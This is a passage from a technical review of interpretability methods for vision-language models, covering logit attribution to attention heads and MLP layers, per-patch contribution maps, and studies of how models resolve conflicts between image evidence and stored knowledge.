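Lieberum and colleagues found heads of this kind in Chinchilla. They applied DLA to 128 questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge. Of the model's more than 5,000 heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive direct contributions to the right letter. The head with the largest contribution was a "correct letter" head, their term for a head that attends from the last position to the letter of the right option and raises that letter's logit. Other heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option was right.

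The correct letter heads depend on information from elsewhere, because each letter comes before its option's text and the causal mask keeps that text out of the vector at the letter's position. Lieberum and colleagues traced part of the missing information to "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the text of the right option and write to the last position, where the correct letter heads use the result in their queries. The most prominent content gatherer had a much larger total effect on the answer than its direct contribution. In a VLM, a head that reads the dog's colour from the image could work in the same way, helping to determine which letter the model chooses while receiving almost no DLA score for "B".

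Later work on smaller text-only models also separates the choice of an option from the choice of its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear classifiers on the intermediate vectors of a Llama and a Qwen model. A classifier could predict the winning option immediately after the last option in the prompt. When they reassigned the letters without moving the options, the classifier could still identify the winning option there but not its new letter, which it could identify only near the end of the prompt. But copying this signal between runs at the earlier position hardly changed the answer, so the model may not use the information in the form the classifier reads.

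Unusual labels can add another stage. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used options labelled Q, Z, R and X. Two of its three models sometimes gave high intermediate scores to A, B, C and D first, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers. An attribution that compares "Q" with "Z" would miss the earlier stage.

The way answer options are written can greatly affect a VLM's accuracy. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven VLMs with 48 equivalent ways of labelling and separating the same options. One model's accuracy on one dataset differed by nearly 50 percentage points between two formats. They trace part of the problem to tokenizers that merge a bracket and a letter into a single token, "(A", so the token "A" never appears in the prompt. A head that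 copies the letter then has no "A" token to copy.

An option's wording can also affect its letter's score. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that VLMs favour long wrong options. It attributes this to the language model overriding the visual evidence, because text tokens in longer options attend slightly more to the image. But the correlation is only 0.063, or about 0.4% of the variation, and more attention to the image doesn't show that the model extracted better evidence from it. Not every benchmark is sensitive to how the options appear. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, shuffling the options changed accuracy by only 0.33%, although such a small net change could hide answers that switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

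Averaging a head's scores over several orders of the options cancels any preference for a fixed letter. It doesn't remove the correct letter heads, because they promote the right option's letter, whichever letter that is. Asking for the word "brown" itself, where possible, is therefore a better way to find heads that carry visual information.

### The position at which heads matter

The question "Is this a puppy or a goat?" contains the right answer, so one might look for important heads at the word "puppy" instead of at the end of the prompt. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) tried both positions in LLaVA-1.5. Their method, NOTICE, uses pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. They used activation patching, which meant running the model on one photograph, replacing a single head's output at one position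 with its output from the other photograph, and measuring the change in the logit difference between the two options. In separate tests, they changed the options in the question instead of the photograph.

The largest average change for a head at the marker "Assistant:", which ends the prompt, was about 0.4, enough to multiply the odds between the two answers by 1.5. The largest at the correct answer word in the question was 0.016, which changes the odds by less than 2%. Golovanevsky and colleagues also looked for heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations above average in all three of their datasets, both when they changed the image and when they changed the text. They report six such heads at "Assistant:" in their appendix (the main text lists seven) and none at the answer word.

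The result agrees with how LLaVA produces its reply. The last token of "Assistant:" is the answer position, so heads there can write directly to the logits of the reply. At "puppy", the model is predicting the next word of the question, and what a head writes there can affect the answer only if heads in later layers copy it to the answer position. DLA would therefore give every head at "puppy" a score of zero for the reply. Patching also captures indirect routes, so its near-zero result is more informative than a zero from DLA.

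Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that attention heads in LLaVA play no pivotal role in linking the answer word to the relevant image patches. Their experiment supports a somewhat weaker claim, because they changed one head at a time and could have missed several heads that carry the same information. When they changed the text and patched all the heads of a layer together, the answer word mattered in layers 0 and 21.

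### Answers that follow written reasoning

Many current VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, so the image can influence the answer through text the model has already generated. If the reasoning contains "the dog's coat is brown", heads at the final answer position may copy "brown" from that sentence. DLA would then correctly attribute the answer to heads that read text, even though the colour originally came from the image. Applying DLA at the position just before "brown" first appears would better explain how the model identified the colour.

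The visual evidence may also have influenced many words a little. For this case, *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to each later one. In every head, it takes the earlier token's value-output vector, subtracts the average for tokens of the same kind (image or text) and multiplies the result by the attention weight. It then measures how far this vector points in the direction of the attention layer's whole output at the later token, sets negative totals to zero and averages over layers.

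With these numbers in a matrix $\widehat{W}$, scaled so that the largest entry is 1, VTRACE adds up all routes from one token to another:

$$R = \gamma \widehat{W} + \gamma^2 \widehat{W}^2 + \gamma^3 \widehat{W}^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma \widehat{W})^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer routes. The sum is finite because every step leads to a later token. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 1 and an image patch has a direct link of 0.02 to the answer. If it also has a link of 0.4 to a reasoning word that is linked to the answer with 0.5, this route adds 0.20. A second word with links of 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.12, and the total becomes 0.34, seventeen times the direct link.

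In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the important evidence is a police officer's cap, which influenced the response through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest route raised it to 51st, and adding up all routes raised it to 2nd.

Yuan and colleagues ran a broader test with Qwen3-VL-8B on six benchmarks. They removed input tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original response became unlikely, then restored the tokens in the same order and measured how quickly the response became likely again. With image and text tokens ranked together, VTRACE improved on the strongest of seven other methods by 18.0% for removal and 7.1% for restoration. Without the indirect routes, its restoration score fell from 0.610 to 0.470.

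These tests mainly concern the likelihood of the whole response, including the reasoning, so they give less direct evidence about the final answer token. VTRACE's links also measure agreement with an attention layer's output, not effects on a logit. VTRACE scores tokens, so it can help a researcher find the reasoning words that deserve a separate attribution, but it doesn't identify the heads that produced them.

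With longer replies, researchers must also choose which generated tokens to analyse. *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for heads that specialise in functions such as recognising objects or doing arithmetic. The researchers used a separate language model to pick the most important words of each reply, averaged each head's output over these words and trained a classifier to recognise the function from the average. For a reply about the glaze on a chicken, the chosen words were "glaze", "light", "brown", "glossy" and "texture".

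The maps of important heads hardly changed when Jiang and colleagues used one, three or five words, or had a different language model pick them, but these variations all select words that carry the content of the reply. Using the first or last token instead made a large difference in at least one case, arithmetic in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Suppressing heads chosen from the content words reduced the model's score to 2.4%, while suppressing heads chosen from the first or last token left it at 90% or above, about the same as suppressing random heads. The classifier's input also mattered, since the score stayed at 85% when the classifier saw each head's output without the average output of its layer. The maps also shifted noticeably when the main question or the earlier reasoning steps were removed from the prompt.

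## Tracing a head's contribution back to image regions

In the invented example of the brown dog and the orange pillow, head A adds 1.6 to the logit difference between "brown" and "orange", but we can't tell from that total which part of the photograph the contribution came from. A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so we can split its contribution by position, including the positions of the image tokens, just as we split a logit by head.

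### One term per position

A head writes an average of value-output vectors, in which the attention weight $\alpha_p$ sets the share of position $p$. Its direct contribution to the logit difference is therefore

$$\sum_{p} \alpha_p\, s_p, \qquad s_p = \frac{(\hat{u}_{\text{brown}} - \hat{u}_{\text{orange}}) \cdot W_O W_V \tilde{x}_p}{\sigma_T}.$$

The score $s_p$ is what the head would add if it attended only to position $p$. Multiplying $s_p$ by the attention weight on $p$ gives what that position actually adds. Zeng and colleagues used a similar product to compare the influence of the system prompt and the user's message.

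Suppose head A's 1.6 breaks down as follows. Each score is an average over the group's tokens, weighted by attention, and the rest of the photograph gets almost no attention.

| Tokens | Attention weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patches | 0.30 | 5.0 | 1.50 |
| Pillow patches | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Text tokens | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.60 |

The pillow gets half of head A's attention but supplies only 3% of its contribution, while the dog gets 30% of the attention and supplies 94%. The pillow's score of 0.1 means that whatever the head takes from the pillow favours neither colour. This suggests that the head doesn't copy colour from every region it attends to. If it did, it would write "orange" when attending to the pillow, and the score would be clearly negative.

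Different positions can also make contributions of opposite sign within a head. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) gave a text-only Llama model pairs of conflicting instructions and added up the contributions of each instruction's tokens over all heads. When the system prompt conflicted with the user's message, their contributions to the predicted token's logit had opposite signs in 25.61% of prompts. Zeng expresses each instruction's contribution as a share of the sum of the two, which can mislead in the same way as a head's percentage of the logit difference. For images, it is safer to map the signed contributions, with different colours for positive and negative values.

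The split is exact for this run, but it treats the attention weights as fixed. If head A could not attend to the pillow, the softmax would redistribute the pillow's weight among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. The dog's weight would rise to 0.60 and the text's to 0.40, and the head would contribute 3.1 instead of 1.6. The pillow therefore nearly halves the head's contribution by drawing attention away from the dog, even though it adds almost nothing to the answer directly.

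Some models, such as the Qwen2.5 family, add a bias to their value vectors. This bias gives every position a contribution proportional to its attention weight, so part of the contribution map is a copy of the attention map. Moving the bias to a separate term before drawing the map avoids this.

### Attention maps and contribution maps

The simplest heat map shows one head's attention weights over the image. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) notes that researchers often use attention weights as a proxy for what a model focuses on. For head A, this map would be brightest on the pillow.

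A second common map averages the attention weights over all heads, so each of LLaVA's 1,024 heads has the same influence on the map whether or not it affects the answer. Head A supplies two-thirds of the logit difference, but if the other 1,023 heads gave the dog an average weight of 0.0200, including head A would raise the average only to 0.0203.

A contribution map shows $\alpha_p s_p$ for each image token. For head A it would be bright on the dog and almost blank on the pillow. Contributions are in logits, so one can add up the maps of several heads, and heads with little direct effect barely change the total. In the example, the heads together contribute 2.7 to the logit difference of 2.4. The MLP layers' −0.4 and the starting embedding's +0.1 don't appear on any map. An MLP layer at the answer position applies a non-linear function to a vector that already combines information from many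 patches, so its output can't be split exactly by position.

Some measures account for a token's value vector as well as its attention weight. *Focus Matters* (2026) measures how much of each token's value content reaches the output of an attention layer in VLMs. In the layers where attention separates tokens most sharply, low-attention tokens influence the output more than their weights suggest, though they don't dominate it. *VisiPruner* (2025) finds the opposite pattern in attention sinks among the image tokens, which receive high attention but have small value vectors. Neither measurement shows which answer a token supports, and a token can strongly affect a head's output without favouring "brown" over "orange".

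*Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a different kind of heat map by comparing the final vector at each image token with the unembedding vectors of a word. The map shows where in the image the word can be decoded from those vectors. It doesn't use the answer position, so it can't show whether any head carried that information there, which is what a contribution map measures.

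### From image tokens to pixels

Drawing any of these maps requires placing each image token on the photograph. LLaVA-1.5 divides its input image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and orders the tokens row by row. Counting from zero, image token 300 lies in row 12 and column 12. If the original photograph measured 640 by 480 pixels and the software cropped it to a central square, that square would start 80 pixels from the left edge, and each patch would cover 20 by 20 pixels of the original. Token 300 would then cover pixel columns 320 to 339 and pixel rows 240 to 259. Stretching the map over the whole photograph instead of the cropped square would misplace most patches.

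Since Qwen2-VL, Qwen models have resized the whole image and let the number of tokens vary with its size in small steps, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes. They also merge each 2 by 2 block of patches into one token. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the resulting token counts. Qwen2.5-VL has 14-pixel patches, so a token covers 28 by 28 pixels and an image of 896 by 896 pixels yields 1,024 tokens. Qwen3-VL has 16-pixel patches, so a token covers 32 by 32 pixels and the same image yields 784. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels becomes 15 rows of 20 tokens in Qwen3-VL. Arranging these 300 tokens with a different row length would scramble the map, so it is best to record the grid's dimensions during the run. No map can separate details within a merged block, because the language model receives only one vector for it.

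Other models, such as the InternVL family, cut a large image into square tiles, encode each tile separately and usually add a small version of the whole image. The dog then appears in both the tile tokens and the overview tokens. If the tile tokens contributed 0.9 and the overview tokens 0.6, a map of the tiles alone would miss two-fifths of the dog's contribution. These models add or remove tokens a whole tile at a time, so a slightly larger photograph can produce a different layout.

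The original DeepStack model combines an overview and a detailed view at the same positions. According to Du and colleagues, its language model receives 576 tokens from a 336-pixel view of a square photograph and later adds four sets of 576 features from a 672-pixel version at the same positions. The per-position formula gives each position one number, which it can't divide between the two views. In Qwen3-VL, the additional features come from the same grid as the main ones, so their location on the photograph is clear, but each position's number still combines several sources.

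The encoder mixes information between patches, which also limits how literally we can read a map, but an experiment by Du and colleagues shows that position still matters a good deal. They used synthetic images of two shapes and inserted the features of a recoloured shape either at its own position or at the other shape's. The colour scores changed more for questions about the shape at the position where the features were inserted, and the pattern reversed when the two shapes swapped places. This supports reading a map at the scale of whole objects, but gives much less support for reading it patch by patch, because the researchers replaced all the tokens that overlapped an object's bounding box together.

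Displaying a map introduces further problems because LLaVA's grid holds 576 numbers, while the cropped image has 112,896 pixels. Many programs fill in the rest by interpolating smoothly between patch centres. If a patch on the dog's ear has a contribution of 0.04 and the background patch next to it has none, the picture will show about 0.02 at their border and a gradual fade on either side. The fade may happen to follow the outline of the ear, but each patch has only one measured value. Some interpolation methods even create negative values beside a strong patch when no measured value is negative. Drawing each patch as a plain square looks cruder but doesn't suggest detail that isn't there.

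Programs also usually rescale each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour. A head that contributes 0.01 logits can then look as important as one that contributes 1.6. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* describes a related effect, in which a few sink tokens with very long vectors dominate the rescaled map, and avoids it by comparing only the vectors' directions. This would be wrong for a contribution map, because the length of a value-output vector affects how much it adds to the logit. Using the same scale for all heads, shown in logits next to each map, makes their contributions comparable and preserves the effect of vector length.

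### Following mixed information back to the input

The contribution map credits each position with whatever its vector contains when the head reads it. In a late layer, that vector may include information that earlier layers copied from other positions. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* introduced ALTI-Logit, an early method of accounting for this in text-only models.

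The method first calculates how much each position's vector adds to the logit in each layer, summed over heads. It then estimates what fraction of that vector came from each input token. In the paper's illustration, two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 logits to the prediction "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its total contribution is

$$10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = 6.$$

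The method obtains such fractions for deep layers by multiplying the mixing proportions of all earlier layers. Without this step, it reduces to a contribution map summed over heads and layers. Both versions also work with a logit difference.

The evaluation used sentences in which grammar determines the next word. In "A report about the Impressionists has", the singular "report" requires "has" instead of "have". ALTI-Logit attributed GPT-2 small's preference for "has" mainly to "report", whereas three gradient-based or word-removal methods did not. Across the datasets, the versions with and without tracking agreed with the grammatical evidence more often than these other methods did. The two versions performed similarly, except that tracking helped when the relevant word was far from the prediction.

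An explanation that agrees with grammar looks right to a linguist, but the model might still rely on a different word. The fractions are also correct only if a token that supplies half of a vector accounts for half of each of the vector's effects. If "upon" supplied half of the vector but none of the part that points towards "time", its correct share would be zero.

The assumption would matter just as much for photographs. If 20% of a dog patch's vector came from the pillow, ALTI-Logit would reassign 20% of that patch's contribution to the pillow, even if the part from the pillow encoded only its position. Applying the method to LLaVA's language model would also miss the earlier mixing between patches in the vision encoder. Tracing that mixing back to the pixels would require a separate calculation.

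### The split of CLIP's output

Researchers applied the split by head and patch to CLIP, whose encoder also supplies LLaVA's image features, before applying it to VLMs that answer questions. CLIP's image encoder adds an extra position, the class token, and turns that token's final vector into a summary of the whole image. The dot product of this summary vector with a caption's vector measures how well the image and caption match. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) wrote the summary vector as a sum over layers, heads and patches. They used the caption's vector as DLA uses $\hat{u}_{\text{brown}} - \hat{u}_{\text{orange}}$. Summing over heads gives one score per patch, and summing over patches gives one score per head.

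They first checked how much such a map could leave out. When they replaced the direct contributions of all the MLP layers with their averages over many images, accuracy at classifying photographs fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Doing the same to all attention layers except the last four also made little difference. So in CLIP, the late heads supply nearly everything that distinguishes one image's summary vector from another's. This may not hold in a VLM's language model, where MLP layers at the answer position may contribute heavily.

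Gandelsman and colleagues evaluated the patch scores on 4,276 photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. For each photograph, they mapped the patch scores for the object's name, marked every patch above a threshold as part of the object, and compared the marked patches with the outline.

| Map | Correct pixels | Overlap with the true regions |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution map | 75.2% | 54.5% |
| Raw attention | 65.7% | 43.8% |
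| Attention multiplied through the layers | 60.6% | 40.6% |

Overlap is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, averaged over object and background. The best of the other methods tested reached an overlap of 47.5%. These figures show that contribution maps find objects well, but they don't measure whether the maps show what the model used. If CLIP had recognised a boat partly from the water around it, an accurate map would include the water and score lower as a result.

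The CLIP study also mapped single heads. For a photograph of Paris, a head that responds to places wrote most strongly in the direction of "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches on the Eiffel Tower were responsible. Subtracting one caption's map from another's shows which regions raise the score of one caption relative to the other. This is the image-encoder equivalent of a logit difference.

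More recent measurements help separate the effects of attention and value vectors. In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) took photographs with known object positions and checked whether the highest-scoring patch for an object's name lay inside the object's bounding box. Using only the last layer's value vectors, the patch was inside the box in 21.8% of cases for the smaller of two CLIP models and 26.4% for the larger. Weighting the value vectors by the class token's attention raised these figures to 65.7% and 68.9%. Value vectors without attention weights are therefore a poor guide too, at least in CLIP. The patches' own final vectors did even worse, at 19.9% and 14.0%. CLIP's training matches captions only with the summary vector, which may be why a patch's contribution to that vector relates to language more clearly than the patch's final state does.

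Later work has extended the split to other image encoders. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applies it to a version of CLIP with a convolutional network ending in a single attention layer. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) points out that the formula doesn't directly fit encoders in which patches attend only within small windows. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses such windows. Mapping contributions over its image tokens is still straightforward, because the language model's heads use ordinary attention, but tracing those tokens further back through the encoder would be harder.

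### Colour questions in LLaVA

Yu and Ananiadou brought the split by position to a VLM. They selected 1,000 animal photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and asked LLaVA for the animal's colour. Instead of DLA they used a score called the log probability increase. For a vector $v$ that a head in layer $l$ writes at the answer position, the score for answer token $b$ is

$$S(v) = \log p\big(b \mid x_T^{l-1} + v\big) - \log p\big(b \mid x_T^{l-1}\big),$$

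where each probability comes from decoding the vector as if the model ended there. To score a whole head, $v$ is the head's output. To score one position, $v$ is the value-output vector of that position multiplied by its attention weight.

The log probability increase doesn't need a rival token, because a probability already depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. The score also depends on what the residual stream contains before the head writes to it. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Raising the first token's logit by 2 relative to the others increases its probability from 0.03 to 0.20, while doing the same for the last token increases its probability from 0.64 to 0.93. Both changes add 2 to the logit difference, but they raise log probability by about 1.8 and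 0.4. A head that writes after the answer has already become likely therefore gets a lower score than an earlier head with the same output. The scores of several vectors add up only approximately, so they don't divide the final prediction exactly.

The 2023 study also compared log probability increase with a score similar to DLA, which decodes a vector without the residual stream. It used each score to choose ten MLP neurons and set them to zero. In Llama-7B, the average probability of the right answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2% with neurons chosen by log probability increase and to 10.8% with those chosen by the DLA-like score. In GPT-2 large, it fell from 7.1% to 3.4% and 3.6%, respectively. Log probability increase had a small advantage in both models, but the comparison covered neurons in text-only models, not heads or image patches.

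For the photographs, Yu and Ananiadou examined the most important heads and the 20 highest-scoring positions. When they decoded the weighted value-output vectors at these positions, the correct colour had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.719, compared with 0.017 for a random colour. But they had chosen the positions because these vectors raised the probability of the correct colour, so the selection partly explains its high rank. The results for animals are stronger evidence because the researchers did not use the animals to choose the positions. In the heads' input vectors at these positions, the correct animal had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.318, compared with 0.0004 for a different animal.

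A high rank also does not imply a large logit difference. The correct colour usually came near the top of the list, but its logit exceeded the random colour's by only 0.09 at these positions. In a parallel test, the researchers replaced each photograph with a sentence such as "Dog is brown" and gave it to Vicuna, the language model from which LLaVA was built. In that test, the difference was 2.56, and the colour word accounted for 99.82% of the total log probability increase. This contrast suggests that many patches in a photograph each supply a little of the colour information.

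Changing the question also affected attention to text more than attention to the image. When the question named another animal, Vicuna's attention to the colour word fell by almost two-thirds, from 0.768 to 0.279, while attention at LLaVA's top 20 positions fell by less than a third. Choosing which patches to read seems to depend less on the question's exact wording than choosing which word to read, possibly because patches showing an animal match a question about any animal fairly well.

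Yu and Ananiadou then ranked the heads. Eight of the ten most important heads for LLaVA's answers about photographs were also among the ten most important for its answers about sentences. Eight of the top ten for sentences were also in the top ten for Vicuna, which had never received any images. Head 6 in layer 19 accounted for 6.2% of the importance in LLaVA for sentences and 19.4% for photographs. The researchers conclude that visual training strengthened abilities Vicuna's heads already had. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reaches a compatible view by examining the words that heads write. Some of its highest-ranked heads write words clearly related to the answer, and the paper suggests that the image tokens may already be partly in textual form when the heads retrieve them. Colour is an unusually simple property,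 though, so the same heads need not dominate for questions about counting or spatial relations.

In the photograph that inspired this report's example, when the question was about the dog's colour, attention averaged over all heads was higher on the pillow than on the dog, while the log probability increase highlighted patches on the dog. But the two methods differ in two ways, because the averaged map ignores both which heads matter and what they copy. A map of attention in only the most important heads might also have highlighted the dog. Comparing all three maps would have shown how much the value-output vectors add.

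The researchers inspected the heat maps for 200 random examples case by case and observed that the highest-scoring patches belonged to the animals, but they report no measure of overlap like the one for CLIP. It is therefore unclear how often the maps fail, and people who know the right answer may be generous in judging whether a bright area fits it.

Yu and Ananiadou also used the maps to explain a mistake. Asked for the colour of the left of two bottles, LLaVA wrongly answered "red", and the map highlighted the bottom of the left bottle. They inferred that the model had interpreted "left" correctly but had taken the colour from too few patches. The map is consistent with that account, but it doesn't rule out that the highlighted tokens carried colour information from the other bottle. Hiding each patch in turn would be a more direct test, but it takes 577 runs of the model instead of one,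 which is why Yu and Ananiadou present speed as an advantage of their method. They report that a complete explanation takes under two seconds on one graphics processor. Even if every run took that long, 577 runs would take less than 20 minutes, so the test is practical for a single puzzling answer.

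## Heads and MLP layers when the image contradicts stored knowledge

A model can get the colour of a particular dog only from the photograph, but it could also answer many other questions from knowledge acquired in training. The two sources can disagree. If a picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, the picture supports "sun" and stored knowledge supports "moon". Researchers can use such conflicts to see which components favour which source. MLP layers are also relevant here because much work on text-only models has located stored facts in them.

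### What an MLP layer's contribution means

An MLP layer has a DLA score like any other component, but it has no attention map. We can split its score by neuron instead. A neuron is one coordinate of the layer's intermediate vector, the one between its first and last matrix multiplications. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$, and the last matrix holds the output vector $w_i$ for it, the layer writes $\sum_i a_i w_i$ into the residual stream. Each neuron therefore contributes

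$$\frac{a_i\,(\hat{u}_{\text{sun}} - \hat{u}_{\text{moon}}) \cdot w_i}{\sigma_T}$$

to the logit difference between "sun" and "moon". The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so this gives 352,256 numbers for one answer. Gemma 3 normalises each MLP layer's output a second time and needs the same correction as for heads.

The output vector $w_i$ is part of the model's weights, so its dot product with the answer direction is the same for every picture. If a neuron's output vector points towards "moon" and away from "sun", the input changes only how strongly the neuron activates. In models with a gating step, the activation can also be negative, which reverses the preference. Heads are more flexible because their output depends on the content of the positions they attend to.

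An MLP layer can also pass on information that earlier heads brought in. Suppose a simplified neuron's activation equals its input when the input is positive and is zero otherwise. An earlier head that read the sun in the picture adds 3 to the input, and everything else in the stream adds −2, so the activation is 1. Removing the head would lower the activation to 0, and removing everything else would raise it to 3. Measured this way, the head contributes 1 and the rest contributes −2, which sum to −1 rather than 1, so there is no unique way to divide the neuron's contribution between them. DLA credits the neuron's whole contribution to the MLP layer.

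When an MLP layer pushes the answer towards "moon", its score alone doesn't show whether the layer is retrieving a stored fact or amplifying a signal that earlier heads copied from the words "wolf" and "howling".

### Prompts that set the picture against common knowledge

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, studied this conflict in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, and in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They built the WHOOPS-AHA! dataset from an existing collection of 500 pictures of implausible scenes. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence that doesn't hint at anything unusual, such as "The wolf is howling at the". GPT-4o also listed single words that complete it according to common knowledge ("moon", "night") and words that fit the picture ("sun", "daylight").

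From these lists, Ortu and colleagues picked two words per prompt for each model. The knowledge word was the most probable one on its list when the model saw only the text, and the image word was the most probable one on its list when the model also saw the picture. They dropped prompts for which the image word was already more probable than the knowledge word without the picture, which left 436 for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma 3. This selection makes the conflict clearer, but it leaves out any other word on the knowledge list that might have overtaken the chosen one once the model saw the picture.

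Given only the text, LLaVA-NeXT assigned "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%. In Gemma 3, "moon" fell from 100% to 0.02%, and "sun" reached 44%. The logit difference in favour of "sun" was therefore about 0.4 in LLaVA-NeXT and 7.7 in Gemma 3. The study's main measure doesn't reflect the size of this difference. Ortu and colleagues call it factual accuracy, and define it as the share of prompts in which the knowledge word has a higher logit than the image word. With the pictures present, factual accuracy was 27% for LLaVA-NeXT, so the image word usually had the higher logit.

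### Which components favour which word

To locate the conflict, the researchers applied the logit lens to the output of every attention layer, MLP layer and head at the last position, and counted how often each output scored the knowledge word above the image word. In a Llama-type model, a head's output favours the same word in this test as in DLA. But a head that favours "moon" by 0.01 logits counts as much as one that favours it by 2, so the ranking depends on how consistently a head favours a word across prompts, not on how much it contributes.

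Attention layers tended to favour the image word. In LLaVA-NeXT, this tendency grew from around layer 15 and was strongest in the last four layers. MLP layers more often favoured the knowledge word, most strongly in the final layer. Gemma 3 showed the same general pattern.

Only a few individual heads strongly and consistently favoured one word over the other, and most of these were in the final layers. Ortu and colleagues selected the 20 heads that most consistently favoured the image word and the 20 that most consistently favoured the knowledge word. Heads in each group favoured their group's word in 85% of cases on average. Each group makes up about 2% of LLaVA-NeXT's 1,024 heads.

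These labels describe only a head's overall preference. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) splits each head's output exactly into a part from image tokens and a part from text tokens, and looks for heads whose two parts have effects of opposite sign. A knowledge-favouring head could still take evidence for "sun" from the image if its text part outweighs that evidence.

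### Changing the selected heads

Ortu and colleagues then tested whether the selected heads affect the prediction. At the last position, they multiplied the image-favouring heads' attention weights on image tokens by $1 - \lambda$ and the knowledge-favouring heads' attention weights on text tokens by $1 + \lambda$, with $\lambda$ ranging from −3 to 3. Positive values should favour the knowledge word, and negative values the image word.

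In LLaVA-NeXT, the intervention raised factual accuracy from 27% to 74% in one direction and lowered it to 16% in the other. In Gemma 3, it raised factual accuracy to 83%, a gain of 59 or 65 percentage points depending on the starting value. The paper gives that value as 24% where it introduces the dataset and 18% where it describes the intervention, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

A large gain is possible even if these heads don't normally supply most of the evidence for the image word. At $\lambda = 3$, the image attention of the image-favouring heads is multiplied by −2, not just set to zero. Suppose that these heads together add 0.3 to the logit difference in favour of "sun" through the image tokens. The intervention would turn this into −0.6, a change of 0.9. That is more than twice the 0.4 by which "sun" led in LLaVA-NeXT, even before counting the effect of the knowledge-favouring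 heads, whose text attention is four times its usual strength.

Factual accuracy also compares only two words. In LLaVA-NeXT, the knowledge word's average rank in the whole vocabulary worsened from 3rd to 31st at $\lambda = 3$. The intervention often put "moon" ahead of "sun", but at that setting another word often ranked above both. LLaVA-NeXT's picture captions remained coherent at $\lambda = 3$ but broke down into repeated fragments at $\lambda = 10$.

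Applying the same kind of change to 100 randomly chosen heads did not substantially affect factual accuracy. This supports the choice of heads, although one random set is a limited control. Ortu and colleagues also chose 20 heads per group because that number gave the highest factual accuracy after the intervention, so the choice was not independent of the test.

A second dataset, Visual CounterFact, provides better evidence that the selection generalises. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built it for *Pixels Versus Priors*, using realistic pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. Ortu and colleagues repeated their search on it with prompts like "The color of the strawberry is". Of the 20 image-favouring heads, 13 in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma 3 were the same as before, and 10 of the 20 knowledge-favouring heads were also the same. Two random sets of 20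 heads in LLaVA-NeXT would share 0.4 heads on average. Positive values of $\lambda$ again increased factual accuracy. Negative values did little, because both models already followed the picture in most cases.

The researchers also changed the last three MLP layers at the final position, which barely affected factual accuracy. They conclude that attention heads mainly determine the outcome of the conflict. This seems at odds with the final MLP layer's strong preference under the logit lens, but that preference was measured by frequency, and a layer can favour the knowledge word in most prompts while contributing little to the logit difference. Comparing the layers' DLA scores in logits would show whether this explains the weak effect. The test also left out all earlier MLP layers, whose outputs can influence later heads.

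### Do these heads serve vision in general?

Ortu and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3 use the image-favouring heads for all visual questions. They set these heads' attention to image tokens to zero and ran the models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Accuracy stayed at 87% for LLaVA-NeXT and 84% for Gemma 3. Without any picture, both models fell to 50%, the level of guessing. The researchers infer that the heads form a dedicated mechanism for resolving conflicts.

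The result shows that the models can answer these questions without reading the image through the 20 heads at the last position, but it is weaker evidence that the heads work only under conflict. The intervention on POPE was weaker than the one that produced the large changes, since it used $\lambda = 1$ and left the knowledge-favouring heads alone. POPE's answers are also "yes" or "no". A head that writes "sun" or "blue" may help whenever the model has to name something in the picture, but it can add little to a yes-or-no choice. A closer comparison would be to apply the stronger intervention to the same heads when the model is asked for the colour of a red strawberry, where picture and knowledge agree.

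### Where the image-favouring heads look

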